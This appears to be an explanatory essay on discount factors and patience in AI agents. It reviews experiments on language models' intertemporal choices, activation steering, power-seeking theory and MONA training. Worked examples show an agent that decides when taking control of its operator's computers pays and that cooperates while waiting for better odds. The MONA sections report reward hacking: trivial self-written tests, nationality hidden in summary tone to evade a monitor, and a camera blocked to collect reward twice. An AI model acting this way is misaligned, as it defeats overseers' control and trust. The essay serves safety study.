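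The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't imply that larger models give considerable weight to the future, though the paper also infers this from it. Under a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month, a reward 60 months away has less than 2 percent of its full weight, compared with 55 percent under a constant discount rate of 1 percent a month. People also produce hyperbolic curves in arithmetic tasks with no delay, so a model's curve might come from errors or from imitating human answers.

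### Money that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a payment would miss a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Most versions of the question stated when the outcome would matter. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

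| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 88% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, chose money that would arrive too late in about half of cases. With deadlines of one to five years, it nearly always picked whichever option came first in the question instead of weighing the two evenly.

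The large commercial models, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that could pay by the deadline in 95 to 100 percent of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models simply take the earlier payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But that rule also gives the right answer here, because the larger payment always takes ten years. Moving the larger payment to year four would show whether the models were using its delivery date.

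Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it came second, but only 23 percent of the time when it came first. The average of 62 percent looks like a mild preference for waiting, but the model's choice depended mostly on the order of the options.

### Does an answer about money reveal a preference?

A language model asked to choose between $100 today and a larger sum later receives nothing either way, unlike a person offered real money. Its answer may predict what a person would choose or repeat common financial advice, without reflecting anything the model would act on.

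Models' answers also change with the instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented, but adjusted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. The models that handled time orientation correctly also favoured the future when they decided for themselves as AI systems.

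Some of this flexibility is desirable, since an assistant should advise a student with rent due tomorrow differently from someone saving for retirement. But it means a single value of k can't describe the model in every role. Its predictions of a user's choices, its advice to that user and its own choices as an agent could each imply a different discount rate.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed Qwen3-32B's advice by altering its internal activity. They recorded this activity while the model processed short-term and long-term answers, and calculated the difference between the averages for the two kinds of answer. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model advised a user whether to take money now or later.

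| Change to the model | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate sum | Advised waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Strong push towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The multiples are averages over delays from an hour to ten years. At ten years, the amount of money required for the model to recommend waiting was over 56 times as large after the short-term push as after the long-term one. Pushes of the same size in random directions had smaller and less consistent effects. So the model's internal activity does influence its advice about delay, but Mráz and Shenk warn that their direction may also represent related ideas, such as urgency or abstractness. The strongest pushes were also large, at more than a third of the usual size of the activity they altered.

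*Utility Engineering* gives some evidence that models have stable preferences. A single utility function described the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In open-ended questions, the largest models also picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. But these results come only from answers to questions, and a stronger test would use a task in which waiting affects the model's work. For example, a coding agent with ten hours of computing time could choose whether to spend one hour on tests that would save three later.

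### Patience, long tasks and the γ used in training

The length of task that a model can complete measures its ability, not how much weight it gives to the future. A chess program may look twenty moves ahead but give no weight to anything that happens after the game. An agent whose objective gives weight to outcomes a year away may still be unable to plan for next week.

Patience and planning ability can still be related. Mráz and Shenk tested their method by having the model plan transport, meals and accommodation for trips lasting several days. A moderate push towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that its plans passed, and a push towards the short term reduced it. The strongest long-term push also reduced it, probably by making the model's output less coherent. Greater patience might have helped the model plan, but the moderate push could instead have made it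 more systematic without changing how much it valued later outcomes.

A model's patience may also differ from the discount factor its developers used, because training can produce habits that don't involve comparing rewards over time. Suppose a robot trained with γ = 0.9 learns to recharge whenever its battery is low, and its owner then installs a charger that takes 100 steps. An agent that calculated discounted totals would give the rewards after charging less than 0.003 percent of their full weight, so it might keep working until its battery died. A robot that had learned only the habit would still recharge, so it would seem much more patient than its discount factor implies.

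Short-sighted training can also produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note in *MONA* (2025) that language models trained to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

Developers usually train language models with a discount factor of γ = 1, but this applies to the tokens within a response. If it carried over to calendar time, most models would be indifferent between $100 today and $100 in a year. Their answers don't fit that prediction, and we can't infer the γ used in training from those answers.

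### When control is worth its cost

The argument that patience is dangerous applies most directly to an agent that does choose by comparing discounted totals. Suppose such an agent can take control of its operator's computers. This costs it 50 units of reward once, and afterwards brings an extra 1 at every step. Taking control is worth:

−50 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −50 + γ/(1 − γ)

| γ | Value of the later gains | Value of taking control |
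|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | −41 |
| 0.98 | 49 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | +49 |
| 0.999 | 999 | +949 |

The agent gains from taking control only if its discount factor γ is above 50/51, or about 0.98. This threshold isn't a general safety limit. If the agent had to give up only 5 units of reward to take control, the threshold would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

A patient agent may also behave well while it waits for a better opportunity. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an attempt to take control would have a 10 percent chance of success now but 90 percent in 100 steps. Trying immediately is worth 0.1 × 99 − 50, or about −40. Waiting and then trying is worth about +14 today, so the agent cooperates for 100 steps. Its operators would be wrong to conclude from this that it didn't want control.

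Present bias might delay the attempt, but it is a poor safeguard. In the original example, a β-δ agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 assigns a value of +19 to acting now and +34 to acting at the next step, so it prefers to wait. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its own procrastination, will postpone forever, but an agent that does foresee it will accept a delay of at most 57 steps.

### How general is the incentive?

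These calculations assume that control helps the agent get what it wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals this is true of. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V*(s) is the discounted total reward under the best policy, and the average is over many possible reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

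"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that certain symmetries in an environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep more options open. In the basic case, an agent chooses between two branches, and the larger branch contains a copy of everything it could do in the smaller one. If a reward function favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favours the larger. Such symmetries are common where an operator can switch the agent off, because being off leaves it only one option.

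A small example shows how patience matters. An agent can switch itself off permanently or enter a room, from which it must choose one of three places to stay forever. Let the reward for being in each state be a random number between 0 and 1. Staying on is then the better choice for this share of reward functions:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The 1/2 is the average reward in the room, and the 3/4 is the average of the best of the three final rewards. At γ = 0, only the next state matters, so the agent stays on for half of all reward functions. That share rises to 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75 percent as γ approaches 1. Here the incentive to stay on grows steadily with patience rather than starting at a threshold.

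The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states and agents that follow an optimal policy, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also counts how many possible reward functions favor keeping options open, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. An agent rewarded only for being off, for example, would switch itself off at any γ. Keeping options open also need not involve power over people. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power, and they leave learned policies to later work.

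*Utility Engineering* rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and compared these ratings with current models' preferences. Larger models were more strongly opposed to coercive power (power through physical force), although some capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes with non-coercive power. Like the answers about money, these are stated preferences and may not predict what a model would do as an agent.

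### Leaving the long run to an overseer

An agent with γ = 0 would never give up 50 in reward now for later control. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that when γ is close enough to 0, the best policies are greedy, meaning they always choose the highest next reward. But a greedy agent can still act like a far-sighted one if its reward for reaching each state is the long-run value a far-sighted agent would calculate for that state. Its best policies are then also best for the far-sighted agent. The source of these long-run estimates therefore matters as much as γ.

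MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives this job to a human overseer. At each step, training rewards the agent for:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve later prospects. The overseer gives approval without seeing what the action leads to, and training ignores all rewards from later steps. The agent can still learn to write a plan before it writes code, because the overseer can see why a plan helps. The agent has no incentive to take 50 steps toward gaining control unless the overseer approves.

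Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same reward at each step.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its code scored well in training and badly on separate, more thorough tests. Training with MONA produced lower training scores but better code.

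In the second, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

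The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the task. Agents with a long planning horizon blocked the camera with a box to collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The approval has to be independent of what happens next. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

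Rating answers after seeing their consequences made the shopping chatbot more honest, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes can reward an agent for manipulating those outcomes. Rating answers in hindsight seems safer when the agent has little influence over the result, as with a television's specifications, than when it can affect how someone measures success.

Relying on an overseer also brings human time preferences back into the objective. The agent's own γ is 0, but the approval reflects the overseer's discounting. An overseer with β = 0.7 would disapprove of an action that gives up 10 today to gain 13 tomorrow, so present bias could enter the agent's training through a method meant to supply long-run judgement.

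### What short-sightedness costs

A short-sighted agent also ignores delayed harm. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 now and a loss of 1,000 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the agent values the loss at only about 0.03, so it goes ahead. It would refuse only if γ were above about 0.933. In the earlier example, gaining control was worthwhile only with γ above 0.98, so an agent with γ between these two values would avoid both kinds of harm. But if gaining control meant giving up a reward of only 5, no value of γ would avoid both. A designer who doesn't know these amounts in advance can't rely on finding a safe middle value. Under MONA, the overseer has to foresee the delayed loss and withhold approval.

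MONA doesn't prevent a programming agent from writing code that checks for the expected tests and returns memorised answers, because this takes only one step. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to cause unacceptable damage. This might severely restrict a very capable system.

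Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted model. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue such a strategy for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it by other means.

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate may miss good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Training with a longer horizon can restore some of the agent's ability to find such strategies. In the grid experiment, agents trained with some intermediate horizons performed well without the camera trick even when the approval was quite inaccurate, but agents trained with still longer horizons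 used the trick again.

Writing in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where they could not tolerate even rare, well-hidden failures.
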